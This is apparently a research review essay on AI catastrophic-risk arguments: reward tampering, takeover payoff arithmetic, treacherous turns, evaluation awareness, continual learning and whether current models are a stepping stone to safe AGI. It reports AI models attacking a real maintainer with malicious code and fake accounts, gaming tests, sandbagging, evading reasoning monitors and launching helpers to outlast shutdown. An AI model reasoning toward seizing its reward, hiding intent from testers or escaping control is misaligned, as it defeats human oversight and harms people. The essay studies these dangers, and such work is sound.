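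Even if superintelligence requires a search for results, the search need not be ruthless. People pursue long-term goals, and most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and he says nobody knows how to write the equivalent in code. A commenter on his essay suggests that a language model might keep human-like goals from its imitative training while reinforcement learning makes it more capable. Byrnes replies that he expects thousands of years of unsupervised progress inside the sealed world to dilute the influence of that training, but this is weak evidence about a model that has had a few extra months of training. Unlike some fellow pessimists, he thinks a superintelligence could care about things other than results, much as a person can put all their intelligence into being a good friend.

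In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, the computer scientist Michael Cohen called current systems an "unholy hybrid". He said they are technically reinforcement learners, but are weak at reinforcement learning and get their abilities from imitating human text. On this view, the disagreement is about how much reinforcement learning a hybrid can undergo before it loses the restraint it inherited from that text.

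### When a rough objective stops being good enough

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models part of this worry mathematically. It assumes that a designer cannot write down everything people care about, so the agent maximises a proxy, a simplified score that leaves some of it out. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. A very capable agent can improve its score by loosening the limits and rewriting the simulator, which increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted.

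Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's real preferences the proxy must contain if a perfect maximiser is to be safe. When acceptable outcomes are rare, the minimum is roughly

(v/α) · log₂(1/ε) bits

where v is the lowest value that counts as safe, on a scale with 1 as the best, and ε is close to the value that would remain if the agent maximised some arbitrary score. The last term, α, is the highest average probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring about any one outcome it chose. Dividing by α matters because an outcome the designer approves of may turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

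The minimum number of bits depends heavily on the assumptions. With v = 0.5, ε at one in a million and α at one in a billion, it is about 10 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte, which is not much by computing standards. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they think acceptable outcomes are far rarer. They suggest that describing a single full history of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover billions of histories. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows the agent to generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences have more pattern than either version assumes, and models trained on human writing have learned much of it, so an objective built with a language model's help might contain far more of the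 needed information than a hand-written one.

Another of their results supports those who favour mixtures. Suppose an agent maximises λ × (proxy score) − D(P‖P₀), where P is its behaviour, P₀ is a harmless starting behaviour, D measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets how hard the agent pursues the score. Under a mild condition, there is always some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the starting behaviour, however little information the designer can supply. As λ grows, the penalty for departing from P₀ matters less and the danger returns.

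Developers do something similar when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Byrnes thinks this penalty would not help with the brain-like AI he expects, because that AI would have no human-like behaviour to stay close to and would need strong optimisation to become competent. Cohen expects the penalty to become much less useful once reinforcement learning produces generally superhuman agents, because staying close to human behaviour would hold them back. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their theorem applies to models whose weights stay fixed after release, as is the case for most language models, because such models do not explicitly maximise anything.

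### Seizing control of the reward

The grid agent goes wrong because someone chose a poor way to score it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent might take control of the process that delivers its score, however well people chose what to reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it does something useful. Every useful act so far has ended with a press, so the agent's experience fits two hypotheses: useful work earns the reward, or the button press does. An agent that considers both plausible has a reason to test them, for example by getting someone to press the button when it has done nothing useful. If reward follows, it has found a more dependable source. It then has an incentive to keep the button pressed permanently, and anyone who might release it becomes a threat.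 In his Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen says the chance of an interruption never falls to zero, and the agent can always reduce it further by using more energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which summarises the paper, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen defends each in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and describes how they could fail.

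| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It succeeds without trying to work out where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning something and acts rationally on the result | Designers make it pessimistic about uncertain actions, or keep it close to human behaviour |
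| It does not dismiss in advance the idea that its goal is the physical reward signal | It has only ever experienced a toy world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test that idea cheaply | It cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | Physical containment leaves it too few actions |
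| It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that capable |

Cohen is least confident in the assumption about rational learning. He puts a 40% chance on it failing for at least 40% of very advanced agents, but only a 5% chance on the assumption about beating opponents failing for even 1% of them. He puts the total chance of survival by any route, including laws that ban such agents, at no more than 61%, which implies at least a 39% risk of existential catastrophe. These are personal judgements, more useful for seeing which steps he finds weakest than as a forecast.

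Cohen's critics mostly attack his first assumption, at least as he interprets it. Some AI safety researchers deny that an agent trained with reward will come to pursue reward, noting that people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen answers that people have innate drives as well as learned ones. He also argues that an agent dropped into an unfamiliar video game has to find out what earns points, and that an agent that discovers this strategy in games will find that it works elsewhere too. This is a good argument that a capable agent must be able to reason about where reward comes from, but it does not establish that the agent will pursue reward everywhere. A person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Astra can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, but that skill does not require any interest in controlling the computer that keeps the score.

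*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out principles for designing agents with no incentive to tamper with their rewards. Cohen objects that an agent that leaves its reward function alone could still feed it false observations. He argues that the proposed remedy for this requires a complete model of the world, which nobody can write.

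### What a takeover would have to be worth

Whether seizing the reward pays depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, observe that an agent which took over the world and neutralised every threat could give itself maximal reward from then on. The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an agent runs for T steps and earns 0.8 per step by obeying, for a total of 0.8T. A takeover costs c steps, during which it earns nothing. With probability p the takeover succeeds, and the agent then earns 1 per step for the remaining time. A failed attempt earns nothing at all. An agent that maximises its expected total will try when

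p(T − c) > 0.8T, which means p > 0.8T/(T − c).

Suppose c is 5. Over a horizon of T = 10, obedience yields 8 and a takeover that is certain to succeed yields only 5, so the agent does better to obey. At T = 25 the two yield the same. Over longer horizons, takeover can be the better choice even if it might fail. The chance of success, p, must exceed 0.842 at T = 100, but only about 0.804 at T = 1,000. The same objective is harmless in a short-sighted agent because T is small, and in a weak agent because p is small.

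The result changes if people might switch the agent off. Suppose an obedient agent faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutdown at every step. Its expected total reward over 1,000 steps drops from 800 to about 506, and a takeover that removed the risk of shutdown would have a higher expected total once p exceeded about 0.51. Making obedience more rewarding raises the threshold. If obedience earned 0.99 per step with no risk of shutdown, p would have to exceed about 0.995.

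This example assumes that the agent cares only about total reward, values tampered reward as much as any other, and gives distant reward the same weight as immediate reward. It also assumes that a takeover is possible and that the agent can estimate p and c. An aversion to seizing power, perhaps inherited from human text, would make a takeover less attractive to the agent, and a strong enough aversion would outweigh any gain. So the example doesn't change the conclusion of the argument about mixtures, which is that the outcome depends on how strong the inherited restraint is and whether further reinforcement learning weakens it.

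Cohen has proposed a design that keeps T small. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the current episode's reward. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so the agent can't earn reward by affecting the outside world. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen says people could build this, but concedes that an agent shut away from the economy would be inconvenient for some uses. Companies that want an AI to run a business for years have an obvious reason to choose a long horizon instead.

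### Learning after deployment

When a model's weights stay fixed, developers can examine the same model that people will use, though tests may still miss dangerous tendencies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how training and deployment become a single process once a model updates itself while serving users, and the model drifts away from the version its developers evaluated. In her 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan says that many methods for making models safe also assume the model stays the same.

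Companies have a strong commercial reason to develop such learning, because an assistant that improves on the job is worth more. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the problem may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several reasons why an agent's goals might change. Developers choose their training tasks with some care, but a working agent learns from whatever job it has. People paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people in sales often become more manipulative. An agent rewarded for similar work could change in the same way. Its values might also change through reflection. An agent told to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these conflict,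 and might decide to rank one above the others. A chatbot without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, while an agent that learns would carry it into later work. According to the essay, the danger is much greater when updates are unlimited and hidden in the weights than when they are small and written in readable text.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn in the more readable way, by rewriting their own instructions, memory procedures or tools while their weights stay fixed. Each agent worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and other records filled 89 files. The researchers devised 48 sequences of tasks, which began with ordinary tasks that encouraged the agent to update itself and ended with tasks that tested its safety, with further updates switched off. In one case, feedback on an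 early task led an agent to adopt a rule that was useful there, and it later gave out access information that the new task did not require. Across three recent models, the self-updating agents completed more of the later tasks than matching agents without updates in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they also committed safety failures that the matching agents avoided.

Das and colleagues kept safety tests that the agent without updates had passed, then reworded tasks to bring out these failures in the self-updating agent. Their results therefore show that harmless-looking feedback can lead to unsafe behaviour, but not how often it would do so in normal use. Changing the weights carries a similar risk. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data are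 entirely benign.

Byrnes doubts that this kind of note-keeping could ever amount to the open-ended learning he fears. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. He predicts that the model could not build on textbooks about the subject, because every idea depends on others it lacks and reading does not change its weights, whereas a person would gradually come to understand the same books. Another researcher objects that a model can write explanations for its own later use, and that reinforcement learning could make it better at this. This researcher also thinks that AI research might need few deep new concepts, since the models already know the relevant fields. Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Astra's notes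 on unfamiliar games are slight evidence against his view, but the rules of a small game are much simpler than linear algebra.

Learning after release could also make an agent safer. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues applies to an objective that designers fix in advance. An agent that kept learning what people wanted could ask about cases it was unsure about and accept corrections, so its designers would not have to specify everything at the start.

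### Self-improvement and many copies

An AI that redesigns itself also changes the system that will make the next change. Byrnes thinks many mistakes matter less in an agent that keeps learning, because it receives a reward signal after each action and adjusts. He makes an exception for irreversible actions, such as when the agent permanently edits its own reward function or creates a new AGI. People could read the instructions that the SEABench agents had rewritten and restore the old files. An AI that trained its own successor might leave people much less to inspect, and if each generation arrived sooner than the last, they would also have less time to inspect each one.

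Developers can run as many copies of a model as their computers allow, and every copy shares any fault in the weights. Copies that share a memory could also pass on faults that arise later. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the early example of several coding agents that use the same instruction file. It also describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to post "seed prompts", which other people could use to call up the same persona. In these conditions, a persona or goal that promotes its own spread has an advantage, whether or not developers want it. Yet Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds that only Anthropic, in its report on Claude Mythos, had explicitly discussed this danger for a particular model.

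In the takeover example, extra copies would raise p, and they might lower c by dividing the work. They would also make an off switch less useful. Cohen points out that an agent could start a helper program before anyone noticed, and the helper would keep running after people switched the original off.

Some researchers hope to use trusted AIs to supervise more capable ones. Cohen thinks this cannot work if all the AIs are reward-maximisers, because the most capable one could take control and give its supervisors more reward than people ever could. Byrnes objects on practical grounds that an agent which has spent six months planning a new company will have learned so much that its supervisor could not judge a single decision without redoing most of the work. Cohen is much more hopeful about AIs that imitate people. He thinks developers should build a group of these imitators that supervise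 one another, as a kind of human organisation. But he acknowledges that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective, and so unlock abilities it had never needed for imitating people.

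## Can tests on today's models show how a stronger one will behave?

Developers already test for some of these dangers before releasing a model by giving it simulated jobs in which it could cheat, deceive someone or exceed its instructions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that such tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, meaning a system designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a goal best over a long period.

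Testers could check whether such an agent would escape human control by giving it a real opportunity to escape, but if it succeeds, the test itself causes the disaster. They could instead give it a fake opportunity, such as a sealed computer that appears to have access to the outside world, but this works only while the agent believes the opportunity is real. An agent that realizes it is being tested can work out that people will release it only if it passes, so it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

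Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this failure could come suddenly. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that their tricks work on the most advanced agents of the day, but those papers would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the tricks. He and his co-authors therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

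The dilemma applies to long-term planners in particular because they stand to benefit later from behaving well in a test. An agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode gains nothing from a later release, so it has no reason to fake good behavior for the testers.

### Waiting for a better chance

Nick Bostrom described the same problem a decade earlier in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the "treacherous turn". In his scenario, a weak AI cooperates because people would otherwise shut it down, and it stops cooperating once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom worried that if each smarter system caused fewer accidents than the last, people would wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer, and would be most confident of this just before the turn.

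This can happen without any change in the AI's goals. In the earlier takeover example, an agent with 1,000 steps left does better by obeying if its chance of a successful takeover is below about 0.804. If an upgrade raises that chance from 0.75 to 0.85, the same agent now does better by rebelling, even though every test of the earlier version would have shown it obeying.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed case. But the institute has cautioned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's own tests might not catch this.

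Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a harsher conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers must eventually apply their methods to an AI that could defeat them, however long they practise on weaker ones. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. Their argument also covers failures that involve no deception, since a safety method might simply stop working on a more capable system.

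A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves perfectly for a long time and then suddenly revolts, requires the AI to judge its own strength accurately. An AI that overestimated its chances would rebel too early and get caught, which would give people a warning and a misbehaving system to study. This makes a treacherous turn less likely, but how much less depends on how developers respond. If they train the model until the bad behaviour disappears from their tests, they may have removed the tendency, or they may have taught the model when to hide it.

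### What a passed test is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the model recognises the test. Suppose that before testing, people think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, meaning that it would misbehave if given a real opportunity and would hide this if it could. An honest model passes the test 95% of the time, and a deceptive one passes with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes is deceptive is

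0.10 × q / (0.10 × q + 0.90 × 0.95).

If deceptive models don't recognise the test and only 20% of them pass, q is 0.20, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive from 10% to about 2.3%. A second, independent pass lowers it to about 0.5%. But if deceptive models recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, as honest ones do, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many times the model passes.

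In practice, nobody knows which of these situations they are in. If people think a deceptive model is equally likely to recognise all of their tests or none of them, one pass lowers the chance of deception to 6.3%. Each further pass helps less, and no number of passes can lower the chance below about 5.3%, because they cannot rule out a deceptive model that recognises every test. Lowering it further requires evidence about whether models can tell they are being tested, or evidence that a model cannot fake by behaving well.

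### A test with a real way out

In July 2026 UK AISI accidentally gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a real opportunity to misbehave during a security exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as they usually did, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

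During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the task from just before a key step, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the summary that stood in for the model's earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

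With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Testers who relied only on questions would have thought these models behaved much better than they did.

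Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often noted that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI must be running it, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued circularly that because the exercise must have a solution and no other route seemed to work, this route must be part of the exercise. All these arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish a task. They had no access to the training process, so their evidence for that cause is indirect.

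Mythos 5 seems to have been reckless in pursuing its task, and ordinary testing can find recklessness. The incident is not much like a treacherous turn. A model trying to look safe until release would have left the stranger alone, since its testers could read everything it did.

### Why a good score may not carry over

The same team then built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them, again with no connection to the real internet. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back when they did.

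| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
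| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but one of them, GPT-5.5, mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to. Its perfect score was therefore a poor guide to its successors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7% and Astra scored 32%, a rise that Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain. So a test can mislead people about the next model even when the present one hides nothing, since a weak model may do no harm only because it isn't able to.

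The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and gave the right reasons for holding back, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although when researchers asked afterwards, it identified alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

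Astra's results have the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, the 32% figure may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Within a few months, UK AISI had run a test with real internet access that endangered strangers and a safe replacement that failed to convince one of the most capable models.

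Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as evidence of a real problem, because models can also mistake real work for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation. Even that small share could amount to many tasks at a company that uses agents heavily.

Different tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. On the British test, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would think the problem was solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

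### Do models act differently when they notice a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that it lets a model distort the results by sandbagging, which means doing worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities, or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

Researchers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions it in its written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for AI companies, gave a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the experimental models looked for the file containing the grading program. Apollo's later figures, as reported by the news site Forkast, fell from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16%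 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 41.1% for Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs of awareness than in the earlier Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These counts include only what a model writes down. Mythos 5's rate rose from 2% unprompted to 45% when asked, which suggests that a model can often recognise a test without mentioning it. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests. Even a high count does not show that awareness changed what the model did.

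Several experiments have looked for such a change. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when models' awareness of being tested was removed, and rarer when it was added. In a small experiment, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) put two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. That sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the result matches the pattern Cohen predicted, in which a technique that worked on one version stopped working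 on the next.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved *worse* in safety tests than in comparable real situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six showed this gap. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered the score. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

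The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's sentence also hinted at what the test measured. A model may try harder to break in if it thinks a security exercise is measuring its hacking skill, and will hold back if it thinks the exercise is measuring restraint. Tests on current models can therefore err in either direction, and some alarming results may exaggerate what happens in practice. But Hsu and Arnesen's real situations were everyday work, where a deceptive agent waiting for a chance to seize control would also behave well.

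### Evidence that a model cannot fake by behaving well

Many models do not hide their failures, and testers keep finding them. UK AISI ran simulated exercises on Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) describes conduct that OpenAI's own test had missed. Jordan Taylor, a UK AISI researcher, says that in his personal view people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad, either by reading its reasoning or because it admits what it did. He adds that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

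Developers can also make tests harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with users, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them in place of the old one. The new model's input then resembles what it would receive after release, so there are fewer signs of a test. This method should predict everyday failures well, but it is less suited to the worst case, because hardly any ordinary conversations give a model the chance to escape human control.

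Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model reports its reasoning honestly and needs to write it down. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have raised no alarm in a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate. Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than its predecessors' was, and that the model has some control over what it writes there. OpenAI admitted that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model covertly tried to underperform. Apollo said that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model was aware of being tested.

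Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. One method is to find a pattern in those numbers associated with an idea, such as "this is a test", and suppress it while the model works. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card describing this experiment on a Claude model. With the pattern suppressed, the model mentioned testing less often and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects. So the ordinary tests had made this model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Ivanov thinks Anthropic still underestimates how much models notice they are being tested without mentioning it.

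Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, which could reveal thoughts that never appear in its answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that such tools are now the basis for monitors the company runs on models in use. He also says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and that fully explaining how a model works has proven difficult.

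Even an unreliable tool of this kind could be valuable, because it does not depend on fooling the model. Suppose the earlier model, which has a 10% chance of being deceptive, recognises every behavioural test, so that the chance stays at 10% however many it passes. If an internal monitor raises an alarm for 70% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones, and raises none for this model, the chance drops to about 3.6%.

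The monitor's real error rates are hard to determine. Researchers can measure them on models deliberately trained to have hidden goals, and Taylor says researchers can usually find such goals when the model is aware of them. A stronger model might have goals that nobody planted, represent them differently, or learn to keep them out of whatever the monitor reads. The 70% would then have been measured only on weaker models, and nobody would have checked whether it holds for the stronger one.

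## Are current systems a necessary stepping stone to safe AGI?

If nobody can be sure that a monitor tested on weak models will work on strong ones, one option is to approach AGI gradually and check the safety methods on each new system. People who favour this plan often call current systems a stepping stone to safe AGI. The phrase covers three claims: that developers will build AGI from current methods, that researchers can develop safety methods only on real systems, and that society and regulators need practice with weaker AI.

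Each of these claims can be true without the others. Regulators will still have learned how to inspect AI companies from years of doing it, even if Byrnes is right that AGI will come from a new kind of algorithm. And if AGI does develop from language models, theorists might still work out how to control it before anyone builds it.

"Useful" is also a weaker claim than "necessary". If current systems are merely useful for making AGI safe, people have to weigh that help against the downsides of building them, including the chance that AGI arrives sooner, before anyone is ready. If nobody could make AGI safe without them, anyone who wanted safe AGI would have to accept those downsides.

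### Will developers build AGI from current methods?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that people should prepare for "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that developers would build one. It would probably learn by reinforcement, and nobody knew how to make such a system pursue what people value instead of an easily calculated score. But researchers knew roughly how it would learn, so they could already start working on the problem. Even if AGI needed a new idea, he expected it to reuse many existing techniques and share their problems.

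Christiano also calculated how much researchers could gain by waiting to see the final design. Suppose AGI could take several forms, each requiring a completely different safety method, and the most likely form has probability p. Researchers who prepare for that form will be right with probability p, so knowing the actual form would make their work at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is 25%. He thought that having an AGI to study might let researchers work several times more efficiently, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. His argument therefore supports preparing for AGI built from known methods, but counts against the claim that safety research has to wait for real systems.

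By 2025, Google DeepMind was planning on the assumption that current methods would remain dominant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI and five assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | Main evidence | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | More computation has kept producing better AI, and no rival comes close | Use safety methods that fit today's training and could go into use at any time |
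| AI will not stop at human level | AI already beats people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | Have AI help people judge work they cannot judge alone |
| Timelines are uncertain | Forecasts disagree widely, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favour methods that could be ready soon |
| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models predict it if AI automates research | Give AI a growing share of safety research |
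| Progress is approximately continuous | Large jumps are rare in technology and in average AI scores | Prepare for the next few steps and defer more distant dangers |

The evidence for the first assumption is mostly the record of roughly the past decade. Computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of power, chips, data and processing delays that found a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was feasible by 2030. They add that companies have invested heavily in equipment and skills suited to current methods, which a rival approach could not use as efficiently. Investors are willing to fund an alternative, since LeCun raised $1 billion for AMI Labs, but that is not yet evidence that it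 works.

The assumption that the current paradigm will continue rules out less than it seems to, because Shah and colleagues define the paradigm broadly, as learning and search that use growing amounts of computation and data, and increasingly efficient algorithms. Their examples of a break from it are systems that hardly learn at all and human minds copied into computers. Much of what Byrnes fears could therefore count as continuation. He expects a learning system closer to MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by reinforcement learning and planning, than to a language model. His guess that it could run on one consumer graphics card fits badly with the emphasis on scale, but the system otherwise fits the definition well.

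A later DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues defines the current paradigm more narrowly, as large networks that developers train on human-generated data, fine-tune in several stages and release with fixed weights. They report a fairly broad consensus that this approach is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing capabilities include nearly unlimited context, learning after release and robust decision-making in interactive environments. They still call these additions evolutions of the paradigm, because a large research community is already working on them with frontier-scale models. They would count something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, perhaps on hardware modelled on neurons, as a real shift. They describe world models, which LeCun is building, both as a possible shift and as part of the present evolution.

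Their distinction is about what researchers are already working on, so it doesn't help much in predicting which safety methods will remain effective. Learning after release counts as an evolution, yet it would undermine tests that assume fixed weights. Shah and colleagues' plan leaves out a related danger, that a model might learn so much while working that its goals drift. They left it out because they thought models were still too poor at learning on the spot, but they mentioned an ARC Prize benchmark that tests this skill and advised developers to watch for improvement. Astra's scores on a later version of that benchmark are a good reason to reconsider leaving this danger out.

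Language models could lead to AGI without making it any safer. Byrnes fears that reinforcement learning will erode the restraint models inherit from human text, and Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computation as general pretraining, or more. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that if language models did become AGI, he would expect them to invent the more dangerous kind, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people are.

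### How smooth does progress have to be?

DeepMind's continuity assumption is that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computation, data and research effort that go into them. If so, developers can try their safety methods on each system and correct mistakes before the next one, so they do not need a method that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

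They cite a search through the history of technology, which found that such jumps were rare, though several advances each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Average AI scores have also been fairly predictable. One study predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation the model required. Another extrapolated benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 points.

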